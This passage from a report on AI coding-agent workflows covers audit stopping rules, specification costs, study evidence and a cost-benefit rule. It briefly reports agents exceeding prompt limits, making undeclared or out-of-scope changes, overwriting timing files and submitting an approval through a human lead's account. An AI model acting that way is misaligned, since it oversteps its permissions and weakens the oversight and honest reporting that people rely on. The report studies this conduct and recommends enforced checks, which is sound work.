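Abdo and Brom suggest giving these jobs to ordinary software. A program could compare file contents, ignore changes from known sources such as the synchronising software, impose a stop that the agent can't override, and write the request for each review. They haven't tested this, but the professor in the accessibility project similarly switched from auditing agents to programs, for related reasons. People would also need a proper way to request changes during the work, since some of the undeclared changes were ones the researchers had asked for.

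The study has no condition without the controls, so it can't show how many unwanted changes they prevented. The researchers designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code did much of the analysis. Almost all the recorded work used Claude Opus 5, and a newer model might follow the instructions more closely.

### When to stop auditing

A team that uses repeated AI audits has to decide when the work is good enough. In Abenhaïm's project, stopping once the number of findings became small would have ended the audits too early. The 17 code audits led to 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0 corrections. The fifth audit found only 2 faults, but the next three found 7, 8 and 13. Later, three audits in a row found 4 faults each, and the next found 10.

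Applying different stopping rules to these counts shows how much each would have missed:

| Stop when | Audits run | Later corrections missed |
|---|---|---|
| An audit finds fewer than three faults | 5 | 62 |
| Two audits in a row find fewer than five | 11 | 22 |
| Three audits in a row find the same number | 14 | 10 |
| An audit finds nothing | 16 | 0 |
| Two audits in a row find nothing | 17 | 0 |

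Some of the later corrections may have fixed faults that earlier ones introduced, so stopping early wouldn't necessarily have left that many faults in the code. The published counts don't separate old faults from new ones. In both cases, code that has just changed needs another review.

Abenhaïm applied the last rule to the code, but stopped auditing the specification after a single clean pass. The final change touched 29 more files than planned in the specification. This doesn't prove that the specification was wrong, but another audit would have taken little effort.

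Two clean audits in a row are good evidence that there aren't many faults left, but they can easily miss a single difficult one. Suppose *k* faults remain and each audit has a probability *p* of finding any one of them. If all these chances are independent, the probability that both audits are clean is (1 − *p*)²ᵏ. When *p* is 20%, that is about 1% for ten faults and 64% for one. Repeated audits by one model tend to share blind spots, so in practice two clean audits are weaker evidence than they would be if the chances were independent.

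Waiting for a clean audit can also continue indefinitely. The reviewer in Abdo and Brom's workflow found nothing to report in only 5 of 111 reviews, although its instructions described this as the expected result most of the time. OpenAI's agents had the same problem until the team told reviewers to leave out minor points. Abdo and Brom also cite an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which every model kept editing for several turns when repeatedly asked to improve code that was already clean.

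Counting only serious findings is more practical. In the three projects where Abdo and Brom could trace the sequence of reviews, 30 reviews followed one that had found no blocking problems, and six of those 30 found a blocking problem. The document had usually changed in between, so the earlier reviewer hadn't necessarily missed the problem. Those 30 reviews used about half the tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) that the reviewing agent used in these projects. Abdo and Brom suggest letting the user decide on each extra review after seeing its cost.

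A reasonable rule is to stop after two fresh audits in a row find nothing serious. The project should also set a maximum number of audits in advance, after which a person decides what to do. An ordinary program should enforce this maximum, because agents can overrun limits that are only in the prompt. In a study by Dhruv and colleagues that Abdo and Brom describe, one agent reached 67 rounds when the limit was 30. If audits are still finding serious faults at the maximum, the specification may be unclear or the change too large, and a person should check for both problems before running more audits.

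### Who reads the code

All four projects kept the purpose of the work and its rules in files that agents could read, and people added rules after seeing agents fail. Abenhaïm's agent, for example, works under about 250,000 characters of standing instructions, much of it written in response to earlier mistakes. OpenAI's team and the professor turned many of their rules into programs that check the code, and Abdo and Brom recommend doing this. Abenhaïm relied more on written instructions and on repeating the audit.

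The projects differed most in their use of human review. OpenAI's engineers read a sample of the code, mostly after merging it. The professor read almost none, and Abenhaïm read none. Abdo and Brom wanted a person to approve every stage, though this meant approving documents more than reading code. *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), on the engineer Addy Osmani's website, recommends a middle course in which people keep reviewing code but concentrate on places where automatic checks fail or where a choice affects how easy the program will be to maintain.

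OpenAI's later experience suggests that the problems persist. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang about building ChatGPT's advertising product, again with no human-written code. The project used several layers of tests, isolated environments for the agents, and batched reviews of pull requests. Yang still listed sloppy code and unsafe agent actions among the ways the approach could fail, and advised other teams to adopt it gradually.

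None of these projects tried the same work with and without people reading the code, so they can't settle the disagreement. The people who didn't read the code also had unusual advantages. Abenhaïm knew the whole program and could describe its difficult parts in the first request. The professor could draw on years of engineering experience when deciding what a failure meant. OpenAI's product was new, and a person could stop a bad release before it reached anyone. A team that takes over an unfamiliar payroll system has none of these advantages, and a mistake could leave people unpaid.

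There is better evidence for having people examine the finished product. Users of the accessibility system noticed that some documents had lost their meaning, although the automatic checkers had passed them. In one of Abdo and Brom's books, an agent noted four times that the text never mentioned two of the figures, but nothing changed until the researchers read the chapter themselves. Neither discovery required anyone to read code. But this kind of checking would probably miss the clinic's double booking. Reading the code is still worth the time when a fault would be rare and harmful, as that one was.

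More approvals don't necessarily give a team more control. When the check in one of Abdo and Brom's projects stopped the work over a harmless change, the researchers told the agent to resume without asking them at each step. That was sensible in the circumstances, but the instruction also covered later stops that might have mattered. A team will probably get more from a few approvals that it takes seriously, such as those for changes to the specification, the checks and the release. It will probably also do better if software waits for a person to give each approval, rather than letting the agent decide whether a chat message counts as one.

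## What the practices cost and how far they have been shown to help

The four projects in the previous section can't show whether the practices were worth the effort. Other teams have recorded how much effort the practices took, and a few studies compare work done with and without a practice. Most of this evidence concerns written specifications, because the tools for them are popular and leave files that researchers can study.

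### Tokens and elapsed time

Agarwal and colleagues found one team on Reddit that had compared spec-driven work with direct prompting. Its spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and the team couldn't prove that its code had improved. One interviewee complained that 80% of the tokens went on making the plan. Another said that specs never lowered the bill directly and saved money only by avoiding rework. These are individual reports, and people who paid for their own tokens worried most about the cost.

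*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) is the closest thing to a timed trial of Spec Kit. It had agents build 32 features in five open-source projects. The agents took 14.4 minutes when they went straight to the code and 24.0 minutes, about two-thirds longer, when they first wrote a specification, plan and task list. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover slightly different sets of completed tasks and the longer method had a higher time limit. The software also approved every plan automatically, so neither figure includes time for a person to read.

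Human work can take much longer than agent work. In *Spec Kit + Claude Code*, OrangeLoops (2026) describes building a mobile app from existing documents. Claude Code completed 195 tasks in about two hours of recorded time, but the actual time was longer because agents overwrote some of the timing files. Applying the visual design took another four hours. Testing, debugging, creating test data and senior review then took four days.

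Some of those four days went on a whole-system flaw. The agent had written the app from a formal description of the server's interface, but the app didn't attach the user's login token to its requests, so the server rejected them. The company's internal estimate is that two developers would have needed six weeks to build the app without AI, compared with less than two weeks here. Because the estimate compares AI with no AI, it doesn't show how much the specification helped.

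### Reading and reviewing

In *Spec-Driven Development: is it the solution to Vibe Coding?*, Fernandes (2026) reports Böckeler's estimate that she could have built her Spec Kit feature by hand in the time she spent reviewing its documents. An engineer who rebuilt part of a hobby app for Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) complained of "a sea of markdown documents" and long waits for the agent. Among the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, several tool users found long agent-written specs tiring, while some tool makers said that reading a concise spec saved them from reading code.

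People who skim a long specification can miss the agent's guesses, which look the same as real requirements. Fernandes recounts a trial by Alex Punnen, who used Spec Kit to plan a system for searching 180 gigabytes of elevation data. The agent invented a five-minute limit on processing time and wrote it into the spec. It later rejected a better design because it would exceed that limit, and conceded the point only when Punnen objected.

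A written standard also slows down code review. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports an experiment in which five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-generated banking services. They took an average of 48 minutes with an approved specification and design, and 27 minutes with only a description of the service's public interface. The reviewers spent the extra time checking the code against a list of 20 invariants.

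AI can increase the burden of review even when a team uses none of these practices. People often quote figures of 98% more merged pull requests and 91% longer review times. These come second-hand from *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Karwatka, 2026), a company blog post that promotes specifications and takes the figures from Farrag's review of 67 sources. The review time may also consist mostly of waiting for someone to open the pull request.

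Zietsman cites a 2026 report by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which drew on 1,110 written survey answers from Google engineers and found that the time they saved by generating code went into auditing it. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues, which found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards and that experienced core developers did a disproportionate share of that rework. A team therefore has to fit these practices into the schedules of people who are already busy.

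### Upkeep and resistance

Many teams skip the work of maintaining the files that guide their AI tools. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined such files at companies, including rules and coding standards, and found that 73.8% had not changed since the first commit. Some of those files may still be accurate, but agents tend to follow outdated files, so neglecting them can cause problems later. For teams that do keep their documents current, the work grows, and some of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees said that the spec for an existing system can become larger than its code.

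Tests and checks need maintenance too, and in the accessibility project they grew larger than the product. Agents can do much of this maintenance, but a person still has to decide whether a test is failing because the product has a fault or because the team no longer wants the behaviour being tested.

Colleagues may also refuse to take part, and interviewees who introduced specs to their teams on their own often met resistance. One liked the method but concluded that "you need the whole team to switch". Tool users mentioned the effort of setting up the software, unfamiliarity with the command line, and anxiety about agents taking over parts of people's jobs. As with decision records, much of the benefit of a spec goes to people other than its author, so the author has less incentive to write it.

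Requiring a practice doesn't guarantee that people follow it. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of the 263 merges after the rule took effect, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

Specs can improve communication when a whole organisation takes part. A product owner told one interviewee, "Now I see what my developers are doing", and another team said it depended less on its managers and architects. People working alone benefited less in this way.

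### Do specifications produce better code?

Taghavi and Bhavani's experiment separates the effect of writing documents from the effect of checking them. In two of the four arrangements, extra software searched the project before each stage of work and checked the result afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the finished pull requests from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and ease of maintenance.

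| Arrangement | Average score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to code | 3.46 | 14.4 |
| Straight to code, with extra checks | 3.50 | 15.5 |
| Specification, plan and tasks first | 3.51 | 24.0 |
| Specification, plan and tasks first, with extra checks | 3.66 | 37.2 |

Writing the documents raised the average score by only 0.05 points. Scores rose in three projects and fell in the other two. The gain the researchers emphasise, 0.15 points, came from adding the checks to a process that already had a specification, so it does not measure the benefit of specifications.

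Even that gain is doubtful. When people compared anonymous pairs of pull requests from six of the tasks, 19 votes favoured the version without the checks, 8 favoured the version with them, and 33 were ties. The projects' existing tests passed almost every time in all four arrangements, so the results don't show which arrangement worked best. The experiment also stopped after each feature, before a poor design could cause trouble for the next one.

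A specification may help simply because it makes a model think before it writes code. The InfoQ article reports a test of this on small, single-function tasks. Two strong models passed 59% of the time when they wrote code immediately and 92% when they wrote a specification first. But when they reasoned about unusual cases first and wrote no specification, they passed 95% of the time.

On harder work, the way a model receives the specification may matter. When a weak model was asked to build a banking service with 20 invariants, its pass rate was 23.8% whether the prompt asked for a specification and the code together or for the code alone. The rate was 45% when the model wrote the specification to a file and then built from it in a fresh step. That result rests on four runs and could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18), and the second step also gave the model another attempt. The weak model's gain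 was about 21 percentage points, compared with about two for a strong model. If that pattern holds, specifications will do less to improve the code itself as models get better.

Less formal comparisons are more favourable. Kakengi, in *AI Agents Can't Mark Their Own Homework [Case Study]*, had two models build the same project from a standard prompt and then with a spec-driven process. The spec-driven runs caught bugs that the other runs left in the finished program. Kakengi makes the tool used in that process, and one project is not enough to tell how often the process would catch such bugs.

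Some of the clearest evidence is for a much smaller piece of writing, a statement at the end of the prompt of what the agent can do and what is out of scope. Abdo and Brom describe a pilot by Qu and colleagues that tested this with 76 pairs of tasks. Claude Code, running a model called GLM-4.6, acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. An unrequested action isn't necessarily a flaw, but the statement takes only a minute to write.

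### Do specifications help reviewers?

In the InfoQ article's review experiment, the two banking services contained 21 known departures from the approved design. Reviewers found about the same share of them with the specification (52.5%) as without it (51.8%). Repeating the experiment with AI reviewers also showed almost no difference (37.6% with the specification and 37.7% without).

The specification did help reviewers explain what they had found. Reviewers who had it linked 81% of their findings to a particular requirement. Those without it linked none, but this is partly because they had no numbered requirements to cite. More tellingly, they kept writing that they couldn't tell whether the program's behaviour was intended. Removing that doubt could be worth the 21 minutes for a bank that has to justify its decisions to a regulator.

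With only five reviewers, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few faults either way. The reviewers also couldn't run the code, and a specification is probably more useful when somebody turns it into tests. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that reviewers will catch more faults just because a specification exists.

People may also take a review more seriously when it refers to a specification. Zietsman cites an industrial trial by Wang and colleagues in which developers accepted an AI reviewer's suggestions 90.9% more often when the reviewer worked from specifications written by people. The trial measured acceptance, so the reviewer wasn't necessarily better at finding defects.

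### Evidence from many repositories

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on written guidance across many projects. They studied how code changed after open-source projects began using coding agents, compared with similar projects that hadn't. They then divided the adopters by whether their repositories contained saved instructions or other configuration for AI tools.

Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, the results were:

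| Estimated change after adoption | No saved configuration | Some saved configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity (how hard the code is to follow) | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Configured projects added more code than unconfigured ones, but their complexity rose about half as much. Duplication rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, so there is little reason to expect a rules file to stop an agent from copying code.

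The configuration may not have caused the difference. Only 3.8% of the configured projects in this group had saved any configuration before they adopted agents, and the researchers classified every project by what it had at the end. The configured projects were also more established, with a median of 174 stars compared with 55. Their developers may review code more carefully or use better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the result as a hypothesis.

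The gap could also be partly chance. Going by the published standard errors, the difference in complexity between the two groups is about 1.3 times its standard error. If configuration made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear nearly one time in five. This estimate is approximate because it assumes the groups are independent, but they share the same comparison projects. Saving a few pages of accurate instructions is still sensible because it takes little effort, but a team shouldn't expect it to cut any problem in half.

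A larger and more direct study of specifications, Hill's *Does spec-driven development reduce defects?* (2026), examines 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, Hill identifies spec-driven work by signs in the pull request, such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or a structured list of requirements. Most of these are ordinary good habits, and a pull request can have them even if nobody wrote a specification before the code. Careful developers are more likely to link issues, which would make spec-driven development look better than it is. Difficult changes are more likely to have design documents, which would make it look worse. Hill's data can therefore show whether well-documented changes have fewer defects, but not how Spec Kit or OpenSpec would affect a team's work.

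These studies each measure complexity scores, test results or faults found in one service, which are only indirect evidence about whole-system flaws, such as clashes between two features.

### The claim that specs halve errors

Piskala writes that "controlled studies" show that specifications refined by people reduce errors by "up to 50%". Piskala cites two articles for practitioners, Griffin and Carroll's InfoQ article about software architecture and Naszcyniec's article on Red Hat's developer website, but doesn't name a controlled study or say which tasks and models were tested or what counted as an error. These references don't establish the claim, so the 50% figure isn't a sound basis for planning a project.

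"Up to" also doesn't show how typical the result was. In the single-function tasks described above, writing a specification first cut failures from 41% to 8%, but reasoning without a specification cut them to 5%. A headline could present the drop to 8% as an even bigger improvement, but it would be wrong to attribute that drop to the specification.

A similar figure from EY refers to delivery time. *Will AI Specification-Driven Development Redefine Software Design?* promises delivery times up to 50% shorter and 40% fewer defects. EY is a consultancy with an interest in selling the method, and its claim is no substitute for the evidence that Piskala's lacks.

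### A rule for deciding

A practice is worth its cost when

fall in the chance of a whole-system flaw × cost of finding that flaw late > cost of the practice

Suppose a practice takes six hours, and a flaw that reached users would take 60 hours to repair. The practice breaks even if it lowers the chance of that flaw by 6 ÷ 60, or ten percentage points, for example from 25% to 15% or from 12% to 2%. If the chance was only 8% without the practice, it will take more time than it saves on average, however well it works.

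Practices rarely catch everything. If this one catches half of such flaws, the original chance has to be at least 20%. Reviewers in the banking experiment found about half of the faults, so a team can reasonably assume a similar rate until it has its own figures.

An estimate of the harm from finding a flaw late should include everything that finding it early would have avoided. For the clinic, that means phoning patients and rebooking appointments as well as changing the code. If fixing the flaw early would still take four hours, catching it then saves 56 hours, and the break-even point rises slightly, to 10.7 percentage points. Some harm, such as a patient missing treatment, is hard to convert into hours, and a team should give it extra weight.

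Berry's *True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming* collects older estimates of the cost of fixing a mistake in the requirements. Three of them put the cost during testing at 37 to 51 times the cost during the requirements stage. These estimates date from 1981 to 2003, and agents have since made it much cheaper to rewrite code, but not to refund customers or correct months of bad data.

Fernandes quotes a similar test from IBM, under which refining a spec should always cost less than fixing the misunderstandings it prevents. The test leaves out how likely those misunderstandings are, so almost any amount of preparation looks worthwhile if the possible fault is bad enough.

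Practices also overlap. Suppose the chance of a double booking is 20%, and an end-to-end test and a database constraint would each catch half of the cases. Whichever the team adds first lowers the chance by ten points. If the two work independently, the second lowers it by only five more, which is worth three hours instead of six. A team should start with the practice that lowers the chance most per hour of work, then check whether the next one is still worth adding.

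Automatic checks do well under this rule because one check covers many later changes. If each of the next 50 changes has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one break is about 39%. A six-hour check that catches half of the breaks reduces the chance of an uncaught break to about 22%. If a late repair takes 60 hours, that reduction saves about ten hours on average. By comparison, spending an extra 21 minutes reviewing each of the 50 changes would take more than 17 hours.

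How much each practice lowers the chance of a flaw is the hardest number to estimate, because no study has measured it for any of the five practices. A team can start with its own history. If three of its last 30 features caused a whole-system flaw, a starting estimate of the chance that the next feature will cause one is 10%. The team can improve the estimate by recording how each flaw was found, how long the repair took and which practice might have caught it.

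### A script, a feature and a payment system

The hours in these examples are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on what a late repair would cost.

Suppose the clinic's developer needs a throwaway script to combine two spreadsheets for a report, and fixing a wrong result would take an hour. A half-hour specification would have to lower the chance of a fault by 50 percentage points to make up for the time it takes, which is unlikely. A one-minute instruction to leave the original files alone would have to lower it by only 1.7 points. These figures assume that somebody checks the report before using it. A script that edits the clinic's only copy of its patient records is not a throwaway script, even if it runs only once.

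A search box for the reception desk is a small feature that only reads the calendar, and a fault in it might take eight hours to repair. Forty minutes spent on acceptance criteria and one end-to-end test would have to lower the chance of a fault by about eight percentage points to save as much time as they take, which is plausible. Four hours of specifications, plans and task lists would have to lower it by 50 points. The waiting list may involve no more code, but it writes to the calendar, and a double booking could take 40 hours to sort out. The same 40 minutes would then break even if they lowered the chance of a fault by less than two points, and a database constraint would also be easy to justify.

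**A shared payment system.** Suppose three products take payments through one system. If a flaw charged customers twice, the repairs, refunds and complaints might take 600 hours. Using all five practices would take 60 hours, so they would have to lower the chance of such a flaw by ten percentage points to save as much time as they take. A constraint against charging twice for one order takes two hours and would have to lower the chance by only a third of a point, so the team should add that first. A payment system may also need records for auditors, which gives the team a reason to keep its specification and decision records even if they don't reduce the number of faults.

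| Practice | Throwaway script | Small feature | Shared payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A sentence or two, including what the agent must leave alone | A few acceptance criteria | A maintained specification, with acceptance criteria that a person reads in full |
| Decision records | None | Only for a choice that other parts depend on | One for each structural choice, with an index in the context file |
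| Invariants | None; work on a copy of the data | Run the existing checks, and add one if the feature writes shared data | Database constraints and other checks that the agent can't edit |
| Tests of the assembled system | Compare a few results with the originals | One test of the journey that the feature belongs to | Complete journeys, simultaneous payments and failed connections |
| Review of the whole design | None | Leave it for the next scheduled review | Before launch, then at intervals and before major changes |

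Software can also move from one column to another. If the clinic starts running its spreadsheet script every month to calculate staff pay, a mistake will do far more harm than the loss of an hour, and the developer should reconsider which practices to use.
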